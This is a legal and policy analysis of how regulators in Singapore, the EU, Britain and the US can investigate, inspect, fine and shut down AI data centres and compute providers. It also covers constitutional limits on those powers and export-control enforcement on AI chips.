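A licensee that breaks a security rule or a licence condition faces a maximum penalty of S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. If it ignores a direction without a good reason, the maximum is S$100,000. A licensee with an annual turnover of S$300 million in Singapore therefore risks S$30 million for poor security but S$100,000 for refusing an order to improve it. IMDA could still punish the poor security itself, so the lower maximum matters most when a direction requires something the rules and licence do not, such as an audit.

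The law gives IMDA several options between fining a company and taking away its licence. IMDA can censure the company, shorten its licence, suspend it for up to a year, or add conditions to it. It can also reduce the power that a data centre may supply to its computers, which limits how much computing the site can do. An AI oversight body might find this power limit especially useful because it is severe without closing the whole site, though the operator would choose which customers lost computing capacity.

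A company that objects has 14 days to ask IMDA to reconsider, and can then appeal to the minister within 30 days of the new decision. The minister may consult a panel of experts but does not have to follow its advice. The minister's decision is final under the statute. The original order normally stays in force during the appeal, unlike in Britain's gangmaster scheme.

Singapore's approach stops a company from using an appeal to delay a necessary order. But it could ruin a company that turns out to be right, and the person who decides the appeal is a member of the government that set the policy. The bill's list of decisions open to appeal also leaves out demands for information and the minister's emergency certificates.

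### A false incident report

Three hypothetical cases help test the powers. In the simplest, a licensed data centre loses its cooling for six hours but reports a forty-minute outage.

IMDA could demand the temperature logs and ask the engineers on duty to explain them, including any who have since left. It could also order an audit and choose the auditor. The Gujarat experiment suggests that choosing the auditor would make an honest result more likely. The Parliament of Singapore's bill also allows entry to check whether information is correct. A lie about an outage would be fairly easy to expose because each customer knows when its own service stopped. If IMDA suspected a deliberate falsehood, it could require customers to hand over their records.

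Knowingly filing a false report carries up to a year in prison and a fine of S$10,000. A manager who should have known about the offence and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it can also be guilty. The fine is tiny for a cloud company, and if regulations allow IMDA to settle such offences out of court, it could collect at most S$5,000 in a settlement. Failing to report an incident properly carries a much larger penalty of up to 10% of turnover. With these powers, IMDA should have little difficulty investigating and punishing the company.

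A false count of accelerators would be harder to punish, because the law itself does not require data centres to report how many they have. Environmental rules could change that. IMDA may set efficiency standards for computing equipment, including customers' machines, and CNA reports that such requirements could come later. Data centre operators would then need to know what equipment their customers had installed, and that inventory would also be useful for AI oversight.

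### An unlicensed 12-megawatt site

In the next case, the law has taken effect, the six months have passed, and a company is running a 12-megawatt data centre without a licence. The site could hold about 8,600 H100s.

The company clearly needs the sustainability licence. It may dispute whether it needs the resilience licence, because capacity above 10 megawatts does not appear to be enough. An outage must also be likely to disrupt "a large number of businesses or organisations". If the whole site serves one AI developer, the company could argue that an outage would hurt only that customer.

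The authorities should be able to find the site without much difficulty, because Singapore is small and has few large data centres. They also plan to contact companies before the law takes effect, to confirm which ones need a licence, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Dividing the site among sister companies would not help the owner avoid the licence requirement, since the threshold applies to the facility. The owner could avoid it by moving the machines to four separate facilities of 2.9 megawatts each, and would keep 97% of the capacity.

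IMDA could ask about the site's electrical design and, if it suspected an offence, demand records from the electricity company and get a search warrant. It could not use section 48 to inspect, because the operator is not a licensee. After conviction, the operator would face a fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each further day of operation.

These sums are very low for an AI data centre. At $2 an hour for each chip, the site could earn about $17,000 an hour, or $410,000 a day. It could earn back the maximum fine in less than five hours, and the daily fine would take about 2% of its revenue. The offence does not carry a prison sentence. IMDA also cannot direct the site to close, because it can issue directions only to licensees, so it would have to rely on repeated fines or another law.

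A licensed competitor with a turnover of S$150 million could pay up to S$15 million for a serious breach. Because the penalty for having no licence is smaller, a company that plans to break the rules would do better never to apply, which is an example of the displacement problem in enforcement theory. Legislators elsewhere could copy Singapore's investigative powers but should make the penalty for having no licence at least as large as the penalty for breaching one. They should also let a court close an unlicensed site, and punish customers who knowingly use it, as Victoria does with labour suppliers.

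### A dangerous training run at a compliant site

The hardest case for regulators is when the data centre itself does nothing wrong. For example, a foreign developer might rent several thousand accelerators at a licensed site and start to train a model that officials believe could carry out serious cyberattacks, even though the site has steady power and efficient cooling and its operator has filed every report on time.

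IMDA could not simply demand the training records. Its ordinary powers to ask questions and enter buildings are for checking that licensees comply, and this licensee does. Investigation officers can question anybody, including the developer, but only about offences under the Digital Infrastructure Act, and training a dangerous model is not one of them. If the developer had broken another law, the police might be able to act, but IMDA's powers would be of little use to them.

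The emergency power in the Parliament of Singapore's bill applies only when the danger arises from a threat to the continuous provision of a major data centre or cloud service. A minister can then order any person or organisation to take whatever measures are necessary, and refusing without a reasonable excuse can lead to ten years in prison. The minister could act if an AI model attacked the data centre's own systems, but probably not if it attacked hospitals abroad while the data centre ran normally.

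IMDA could also act through licence conditions, though more slowly. It may impose any conditions it chooses, so it might require each large data centre to identify customers who rent more than a certain number of accelerators and to report very large training runs. It must normally give existing holders of a resilience licence at least 28 days to comment before it changes their conditions. A licence holder that breaks a condition could be fined 10% of its turnover.

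A data centre operator could object that a law about resilience and energy does not authorise conditions about AI safety. The objection might fail, because the law's wording is broad and IMDA must consider the public interest. But when the government wanted conditions about economic benefits, it stated them explicitly. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) explains that companies make investment and energy commitments in return for scarce data centre capacity, and that the law makes these commitments enforceable. A legislature that wants customer checks for AI would be wise to authorise them just as explicitly.

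IMDA can also suspend or revoke a licence if it becomes undesirable in the public interest for the company to continue. This might cover a landlord that knowingly hosts a dangerous project. But a suspension cannot take effect until at least 14 days after the order, and by then the developer could have copied the partly trained model to another country.

Parliament could fill the gap with a short amendment that adds an emergency ground for serious harm from a customer's use of computing power and lets investigators question the customer about it. Applying that ground would be harder than drafting it, because IMDA's officers would need to judge how dangerous an unfinished model was. Legislators may reasonably prefer to give that judgement to a specialist AI institute and leave IMDA to carry out the order.

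### Europe stops waiting for evidence

The European Union had a security law for cloud companies well before Singapore, but it initially provided for little supervision. Under the first Network and Information Security directive (NIS), of 2016, authorities acted against a cloud company when they received evidence of a failure, which could come from a customer, another authority or the company itself. According to the directive's preamble, authorities had no general obligation to supervise these companies. The rules did not cover small firms.

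This is almost purely passive regulation. A customer may notice an outage but is unlikely to notice that a cloud company stores its passwords badly, so the system worked best for failures that were already visible.

The replacement, NIS2, came into force in 2023 and divides companies into essential and important entities. Large cloud companies and data centre operators are essential, and most medium-sized ones are important. A company counts as large if it has at least 250 staff, or if its annual turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. The financial test can cover AI cloud providers with few staff, since an accelerator cloud may have 80 employees and a billion euros' worth of chips.

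Article 32 of the EU's NIS2 Directive lets authorities supervise essential entities before anything has gone wrong. They can carry out random checks, regular audits, security scans and on-site inspections, and demand evidence that a company follows its own security policies. If they find a problem, they can issue binding instructions, appoint someone to monitor the company and publicise the violation. When milder measures fail, they can seek to have the chief executive temporarily banned from managing the company.

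Under Article 33, authorities can also inspect important entities and order audits, but only after they receive evidence or an indication of a breach. This condition is the main difference from Article 32. The random checks in Article 32 are probably the most valuable addition, because they can deter breaches by companies that nobody has complained about.

NIS2 lets authorities inspect cloud companies that have not reported an incident, but it does not guarantee that they will. Authorities can set priorities according to risk, and one with few specialists may still spend most of its time on reported incidents. EU countries had to adopt national rules by October 2024, and many were late. The number of cloud companies inspected without a prior incident would be a good measure of how much has changed in practice.

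A cloud company answers mainly to the authority in the EU country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, so officials in the country where its machines are located may have to ask that authority for help. At a site like Sines, several authorities could supervise different parts of the same operation.

NIS2 also excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. Singapore has the same gap because its bill adapted its definition of a data centre service from NIS2, according to the Parliament of Singapore's explanatory notes. A developer with its own data centre might come under NIS2 for some other service it sells, but not merely for having many accelerators. Inspectors who visit a cloud company check the security of its systems, not what customers train on them, unless the training affects that security. DORA has a similar limit.

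### The AI Act and the missing landlord

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with the models themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market, not one that supplies computing power.

The Commission's investigation can proceed in stages:

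1. Under Article 91, it demands documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can ask for access through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, and may request source code.
3. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the market.
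4. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These articles do not give the Commission a general right to question the cloud company that hosted the training. The developer's technical file must state how much computation the training used and how long it took, so the Commission can ask the developer for both figures. The cloud company's billing records would be an obvious way to check them. But under the AI Act, unless the cloud company also develops the model, the Commission has to get those records from the developer it is checking.

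National authorities have broader powers over AI products under EU product-safety law. They can inspect without notice and enter premises that a company uses for its business, which might include a rented data hall. These powers apply to companies that make or sell the product, so they would not allow authorities to inspect every company that rents out AI chips.

Timing may be a bigger weakness, because it is unclear how far the Commission could go to stop a dangerous training run. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass $10^{25}$ operations, which can happen before training ends, but the AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer that never intended to sell the model in Europe might fall outside the Act altogether. Combining the Act's power to examine models with NIS2's power to inspect data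 centres would cover much more, but each authority currently has to stay within its own law.

### Britain's bill and the attempt to add a shutdown

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update rules dating from the first NIS directive. As introduced, the bill would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Singapore's resilience licence and NIS2 leave out these in-house sites. Under the bill, a developer that trained models in its own 50-megawatt data centre would have security duties even if it had no outside customers.

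Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centres, while the Information Commissioner would remain responsible for cloud services. Existing rules let regulators demand information from companies and inspect them for compliance. Where a data centre operator rents space to a cloud provider running AI accelerators, the two regulators would need to share their findings, or each might assume the other was checking the machines.

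Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, even small ones, if a failure at the supplier could cause serious disruption. An oversight body could use a similar power to regulate a specialist company that maintains accelerators at many sites, without making every equipment supplier apply for a licence. However, the bill's test concerns disruption to essential or digital services, so it might not cover a reseller that hides its customers' identities, even if that reseller is very important for AI oversight.

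Under the bill as introduced, the maximum fine for serious breaches was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Ministers could also issue directions in the interests of national security, and the maximum fine for ignoring one would rise to 10% of turnover. Like Singapore's emergency power, these directions respond to a danger to a network or information system. They suit an attack on a data centre, but it is much less certain that they suit a case where an AI model uses a data centre that is working normally to attack someone else.

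Supporters of the "kill switch" amendments wanted to address that problem by giving the government express powers to shut down data centres. Their attempts failed, and the government brought forward its own AI amendment in October 2026. The usefulness of any such amendment for compute oversight depends mainly on whether ministers may act because of what a model is doing, or only because of a threat to the service that hosts it.

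A shutdown could also stop innocent customers' machines, and a false alarm could do serious damage within minutes. These risks are mainly reasons for safeguards, such as a short time limit, a rapid hearing and regular drills to find out which machines an operator can isolate. Without an express power to order a shutdown, officials would have to rely on the company's cooperation or try to apply a law that Parliament wrote for outages and hackers.

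| | Singapore's Act | NIS2 | EU AI Act | British bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Data centres from 3 MW; stricter duties for commercial sites from 10 MW and large cloud companies | Most medium-sized and large cloud and data centre companies | Developers of general-purpose models | Data centres from 1 MW, cloud companies and designated suppliers |
| **Data centres for a company's own use** | Sustainability licence only | Not covered as such | Only through the developer's duties | Covered from 10 MW |
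| **When officials may investigate** | Routine checks on licensees; suspected offences by anyone | At any time for essential entities; after signs of a breach for important ones | To check compliance or investigate systemic risk | To check compliance |
| **(a) Unlicensed or undeclared firms** | Questions, then search under warrant; low fines and no closure order | Duties apply by size, without a licence | Duties apply without a licence | Duties apply by size, without a licence |
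| **(c) Third parties** | Anyone with information about an offence under the Act | Mainly through the company's duty to manage its suppliers | No general power over cloud companies | Critical suppliers, after designation |
| **Highest ordinary fine** | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore | National maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
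| **A customer's dangerous training run** | No clear power unless it threatens a major service | Only if it affects the provider's security | Powers over the developer, uncertain before release | Uncertain unless it endangers a network or information system |

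## What courts allow inspectors to demand

Much of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, where courts can strike down inspection powers granted by Congress or a state. The main limit on these powers is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and normally requires officials to get a warrant from a judge first. No American court appears to have ruled on an inspection of an AI compute provider, so the conclusions here about data centres are inferred from cases about a plumbing firm, a junkyard, hotels and mobile phones.

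### An unannounced visit

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires federal workplace safety inspectors to have a warrant if a business owner refuses them entry, even though the safety law allowed them to enter without one. The case began in 1975, when an inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, and the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant.

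The warrant the Court had in mind is fairly easy to get. The agency can show a judge that it picked the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, and it needs no evidence of a breach at that site. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. A compute regulator might plan to visit every licensed site once and then a random fifth of them each year. A plan that ranks sites by power data and past violations should also be acceptable if the agency writes down its criteria in advance.

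Most companies will let the inspector in, but at a co-location site it matters who consents. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. By the same reasoning, a landlord such as TeraWulf could probably admit an inspector to the generators but not to a tenant's locked hall. The agency should therefore name the tenant's hall and equipment when it applies for a warrant.

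A few industries get less protection. In the US Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), five plainclothes police officers had entered a Brooklyn junkyard and asked for the owner's licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They copied down identification numbers, checked them against a police computer and found that he had stolen vehicles and parts. The Court upheld the search, although the officers had no warrant, because owners in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy. Such an inspection must meet three conditions:

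1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must warn owners to expect inspections and limit their time, place and scope.

A compute regulator could probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because inspectors can wait a day for a warrant to count hardware and can get a warrant for usage logs before they arrive. The third depends on how the statute is drafted. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court approved inspections under a mining law that required at least four visits a year to each underground mine. If an owner refused entry, inspectors had to go to court rather than force their way in.

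*Burger* also matters for (d), offences under other laws. The US Supreme Court held that an inspection does not become illegal just because officers find evidence of other crimes or have the power to make arrests. An inspector who found smuggled accelerators during a genuine compliance check could therefore probably pass the evidence to prosecutors. But state law can be stricter. New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state's own constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a state inspector at Lake Mariner might need a warrant even if a federal inspector did not.

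### A demand for the customer register

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the register because the owner had no chance to ask a neutral person to review the demand before facing a penalty. The ruling did not affect the duty to keep the register, which was not at issue.

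This is a close parallel to a cloud company's KYC records. A court would probably strike down a licence condition that required the company to open its customer register on the spot or face a fine, but would probably uphold an information notice that gave it a few days to object. Such a notice is usually an administrative subpoena, which the US Supreme Court described as a simple form that an officer can issue without probable cause. An officer who reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the register can guard it until the hearing. A compute regulator could similarly order the provider to preserve its logs while a judge considered the objection.

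Officials do not need to suspect a breach to issue a subpoena. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. But the demand must be reasonably specific and relevant, and the inquiry must fall within the agency's authority. A subpoena for chip smuggling records could fail if the agency's statute covers only data centre resilience.

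That requirement gives companies some protection against misuse, though they may have to go to court to get it. Just Security's *Administrative subpoena powers outdated Fourth Amendment doctrine* reports that in 2017 an inspector general found customs officers "regularly" issuing one kind of subpoena against their agency's policy. JD Supra's *Federal Courts Push Back* describes three recent decisions that give companies ways to challenge the Justice Department's subpoenas in health care investigations.

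Inspectors need to take more care when demanding some customer lists. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), a non-profit objected to a state's demand for information about its donors. Mondaq's *Update the Supreme Court's decision in First Choice Women's Resource Centers* explains that such an organisation can go to federal court before a state court has enforced the demand, and that a promise of confidentiality does not remove the harm. The law firm King & Spalding expects regulators to respond by explaining more precisely why they need sensitive information. A demand for every customer of a general-purpose cloud would include campaign groups and churches, but very few, if any, would be included if the demand were limited to customers renting thousands of accelerators.

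Until Congress passes a law on compute providers, the nearest general power to demand information is probably section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, explain that section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and that officials have mostly used it for industry surveys. When they wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, and a permanent oversight body should not depend on a law that Congress must keep renewing.

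### Would compute count as closely regulated?

Supporters of warrantless inspections can make a reasonable case based on *New York v. Burger*. New York's rules for vehicle dismantlers were fairly recent, but the US Supreme Court accepted them because the business was also recent and had grown out of junkyards, which the state had regulated for many years. AI clouds are newer still, so nobody could expect a long history of oversight. With a detailed licensing law, companies would also know before entering the business that they could be inspected.

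The Court's current membership also helps this side. Only two of the five justices in the Patel majority remain on the Court, while three of the four dissenters do. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court strikes down ordinance authorizing warrantless searches of hotel records* reports that Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, both still on the Court, joined a dissent that treated hotels as closely regulated.

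For now, the case against treating cloud computing as a closely regulated industry is stronger. In Patel the US Supreme Court counted only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Los Angeles hotels already needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but the Court did not think that made them closely regulated. Little, in *Opinion analysis*, reads the decision as narrowing the exception to the warrant requirement, and EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the majority's fear that a "narrow exception" would "swallow the rule". If a new licence were enough to make an industry closely regulated, a legislature could remove the need for warrants just by regulating more. Cloud computing also has no obvious regulated predecessor, as junkyards did.

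In Patel, the Supreme Court asked whether anything inherent in the business "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A government could argue that such a risk exists much more convincingly for the few sites able to train frontier models than for every provider with 100 chips, since most cloud computing runs ordinary business software. Even for the large sites, it would be risky to rely on the exception when the agency can get a warrant so easily.

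### The customer's own data

Patel protected the hotel's interest in its records. Customers may have separate rights, and two bodies of law protect them.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies offering computer storage or processing to the public may disclose to the government. It seems to cover most companies that rent out accelerators, but probably not a landlord that provides only space and power or a developer that runs its own machines. The Act sorts information roughly as follows, though its application to AI computing in the examples is inferred.

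| Information | Example at an AI cloud | What an agency normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account details | Name, address, payment method, type of service, session times | Administrative subpoena |
| Other records about a customer | Number of accelerators, how hard they work, volume of network traffic | Court order for a criminal investigation, or a warrant |
| Contents | Code, training data, the model itself | Warrant |

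A civil regulator can use a subpoena. In 2015, the Missouri Court of Appeals held that a state attorney general's civil demands to Charter, a cable company, counted as administrative subpoenas under the Act.

The middle row is a serious problem for compute oversight because the formula for estimating a customer's computation needs the number of chips and their utilisation as well as the rental time, and a routine audit is not a criminal investigation. An agency could argue that "type of service" includes the number of chips, but a court might not accept this. The Act also forbids providers from volunteering a customer's records to the government, with exceptions such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A duty to report large training runs regularly would therefore be much safer legally if Congress made it an express exception by statute. Figures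 for a whole site that do not identify any customer should raise fewer difficulties. In the meantime, an agency can use the Act to make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once.

The second source of protection is the Fourth Amendment. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people had no constitutional privacy interest in cheques and deposit slips held by a bank, or in the phone numbers they dialled, because they had voluntarily shared this information with a company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this rule, known as the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained a week of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search because the records revealed so much about his movements.

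In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that obtaining even two hours of phone location data from Google was a search. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get the data for phones near the scene. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The majority compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

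A model on a rented server resembles those documents more than it resembles a deposit slip, so an inspector should expect to need a warrant to examine one. Billing records resemble bank records, and the US Supreme Court distinguished bank records rather than overruling the old cases. An agency can therefore probably obtain billing records without violating the customer's constitutional rights, although the Stored Communications Act still applies. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) treats access to other digital information as less certain and expresses serious doubt about how much of the third-party doctrine survives.

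Minute-by-minute readings from chips fall between billing records and documents. They could reveal a company's research plans, but not which doctor an employee visits. Both location cases were about people's private lives. It is hard to predict whether a court would give more weight to what the readings reveal about the company or to how little they reveal about individuals.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Chatrie the shrinking third party doctrine what data custodians should watch* (2026) warns companies that they increasingly stand between their customers and the government. A company can avoid that position by not holding the data. Google now keeps location history on users' devices and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. A cloud company could similarly delete its usage logs or design a service that produces none, so a legislature that wants those logs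 has to require providers to keep them.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The constitutional right to a jury trial also limits how agencies can impose penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in in-house proceedings because the defendant had a right to a jury. The ruling seemed to threaten the power of dozens of agencies to issue fines.

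The Court has since approved one alternative, the system under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined AT&T, Verizon and two other phone companies a total of about $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld this system by eight votes to one in June 2026 because the FCC's orders are not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue and prove the case to a jury from the beginning. An unpaid order earns no interest, and the FCC cannot use it against the company in other proceedings. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* also stresses that the statute expressly guaranteed a jury before anyone could enforce the fine.

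This is constitutional but may not deter much. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, predicts that companies will decline to pay and wait for a lawsuit, and that the FCC lacks the resources to pursue every case. Take the earlier example of a provider that gains $10 million from a secret rental and faces a 95% chance of detection and a $20 million fine. If the Justice Department sues in half of such cases and wins 80% of those, the expected fine is

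$$0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 20 = 7.6$$

million dollars, and the breach pays. The Congressional Research Service notes that many companies may settle anyway to avoid legal costs and damage to their reputation. It also suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits, which would help a compute regulator whose cases were a low priority for the Justice Department. Another option is to let the company choose between a hearing at the agency and a jury trial.

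The rule against using unpaid orders makes it harder for a regulator to inspect repeat offenders more often. The regulator could probably still rely on the facts its inspectors found, as long as it did not treat the order itself as proof.

Some agencies can recover a violator's illegal profits as well as impose fines. On the same day as the FCC decision, the Court ruled that the SEC could recover a trader's illegal profits without proving that his victims had lost money, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). This remedy would suit a secret rental of accelerators, which may have no identifiable victim, though Congress would have to give the compute regulator a similar power. Penalties for export violations may also be safer than most from jury-trial challenges, because the exceptions to the jury right have historically included foreign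 commerce.

### Europe: later review and the right to silence

European courts put less weight on getting a warrant first. In 1985, French officials investigating price-fixing among road builders raided 56 companies on one day and took several thousand documents without a judge's approval. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that a company's offices can have the same protection as a home, and that the officials' powers were too broad given how few safeguards there were. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), it accepted that a thorough court review after an inspection can make up for the lack of a warrant, but found that the Czech company had not received such a review.

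A European data centre regulator could therefore probably enter without a warrant if the company can quickly challenge the whole inspection afterwards, but the inspection must keep to its stated subject. In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice annulled two inspections because the European Commission had briefed its staff about a separate suspicion before an earlier search on a different subject. Inspectors may open a new investigation based on something they find by chance, but they may not deliberately look for evidence outside the stated subject. EU law limits inspections "beyond the licensed scope" more clearly than Burger does.

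Individuals have a broader right to silence than companies. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider trading. The Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if the answers could establish their guilt of an offence with criminal or similarly severe penalties, but must still attend the interview. Companies must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, but the authority cannot make them admit a breach.

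American law similarly gives individuals, but not companies, a right against self-incrimination. The engineer who kept false logs can therefore refuse to explain them, but the company must still produce them. A legislature can compel the engineer to answer if it bars prosecutors from using the answers, or evidence derived from them, against that engineer. Singapore's bill allows orders to reveal a password, but such orders are on less certain legal ground in the United States because state courts have disagreed about whether revealing a password counts as testimony.

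### Evidence in another country

An inspector cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host country's consent. Records stored abroad are easier to obtain if a domestic company controls them. After Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. The agency still needs the same subpoena, order or warrant that the Stored Communications Act requires for data stored domestically, so the CLOUD Act gives it no new power to conduct routine audits.

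The country where data is stored may forbid a company to comply with a foreign demand for it. EU data protection law restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. American courts can still order disclosure after weighing both countries' interests, which forces the company to break one country's law or the other's. International arrangements for faster access to data abroad are of limited use to a regulator. The US agreement with Britain covers serious crime, and the EU's rules on cross-border production orders, which took effect in August 2026, apply only to criminal proceedings.

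Banking law offers a more promising model. US authorities can subpoena a foreign bank's records abroad if the bank has an account at an American one. If the foreign bank ignores the subpoena, they can order the American bank to close the account. A compute law could make access to American chips or cloud capacity depend on answering information notices. That would work best against foreign companies that need regular supplies, and hardly at all against a reseller that already has its chips.

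### Drafting powers that can survive

The table lists the drafting choices that seem most likely to survive a court challenge in the United States, where limits on routine inspections are generally stricter. The final column is a judgement about demands that courts have not yet considered for AI computing.

| Power | Safeguards to write into the law | Demand that remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection | Warrant based on a published selection plan; limits on hours and areas | Entry to a tenant's hall without a warrant |
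| Information notice | Clear link to the agency's remit; time to object; preservation in the meantime | A cloud company's entire customer list |
| Usage reports | Express exception to the Stored Communications Act; high threshold | Continuous readings from each customer's chips |
| Examination of a model | Warrant that names the model and the suspected offence | Routine testing on a provider's machines |
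| Interview | Protection against use of a person's own answers | Compelled passwords |
| Fine | Jury trial before payment is due; agency can bring its own case | Binding fines that the agency imposes itself |
| Emergency shutdown | Narrow trigger; hearing within days; automatic expiry | A shutdown that lasts for months without a court's approval |

Mining law also provides a precedent for emergency shutdowns. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed federal inspectors to halt a mine immediately, before the owner had a hearing, when it threatened public safety or the environment. The statute defined the danger and required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. A compute law could copy this procedure, but the danger of an unfinished AI model is hard to judge, so the law should also specify what evidence justifies a shutdown, such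 as a failed safety test or an attack already under way.

Continuous monitoring would be the hardest demand to defend. It would give officials a record of every large customer's work, including customers nobody suspects. In Chatrie, the US Supreme Court objected to a database that officials could search after the fact. Under a safer design, the provider would have to keep the readings for a fixed period, and the agency could see a customer's readings only when a stated trigger occurs. The agency would learn of some breaches later than with a live feed, and would miss any that never set off the trigger.

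## The enforcement record on AI chips and rented computing power

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already investigates companies that rent out AI chips. It licenses exports rather than data centres, and its authority over the chips continues after they leave the US, including in countries where no American court could issue a search warrant. In November 2026, BIS extended that authority to customers who use the chips remotely. That same week, it faced questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore compute provider that it had been investigating since 2024 but had not publicly sanctioned.

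### An authority that follows the chip

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. Section 1753 lets it regulate exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Section 1754 lets it list controlled goods, require licences and take any other lawful step needed to carry out the Act. Section 1762 lets it issue a rule without first consulting the public, so it can act far faster than the EU did under DORA.

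Most of the regulators in earlier sections have authority over companies that apply for a licence, whereas BIS's authority depends on whether an item is on a list. Many foreign-made chips based on American technology are on that list, and they stay under US rules after someone builds them into a server abroad. An accelerator cloud or reseller can therefore come under BIS's authority just by holding such chips, even if it never applied for anything. This deals with part of the displacement problem, because machines moved from a licensed hall to an unlicensed warehouse are still covered by the law, although they are harder to find.

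When BIS suspects a company, it can ask the supplier for sales records, interview staff and carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Visits abroad require the host country's cooperation. BIS can also refuse licences, temporarily ban exports to a company or put it on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods subject to US export controls, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department.

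Except for prosecution, these sanctions work by cutting off supply, so they matter much less to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

### From where chips go to who uses them

US companies have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. From November 2023, the licence requirement also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies that were headquartered, or had a parent headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips as developers built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

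After its January 2024 proposal on identifying foreign cloud customers, the Commerce Department relied mostly on export licences. The most ambitious measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office.

The Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide and given countries quotas. BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a country's quota would have been 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Governments that promised to protect the chips could have received up to twice as much.

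The rule also offered data centre companies pre-approval. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could obtain a universal approval, which limited where they could put their computing power. Other companies could obtain a national approval with a cap on capacity, unless they or their parent company were headquartered in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. Pre-approval gives an agency a good opportunity to set conditions, because the company has not yet received the chips.

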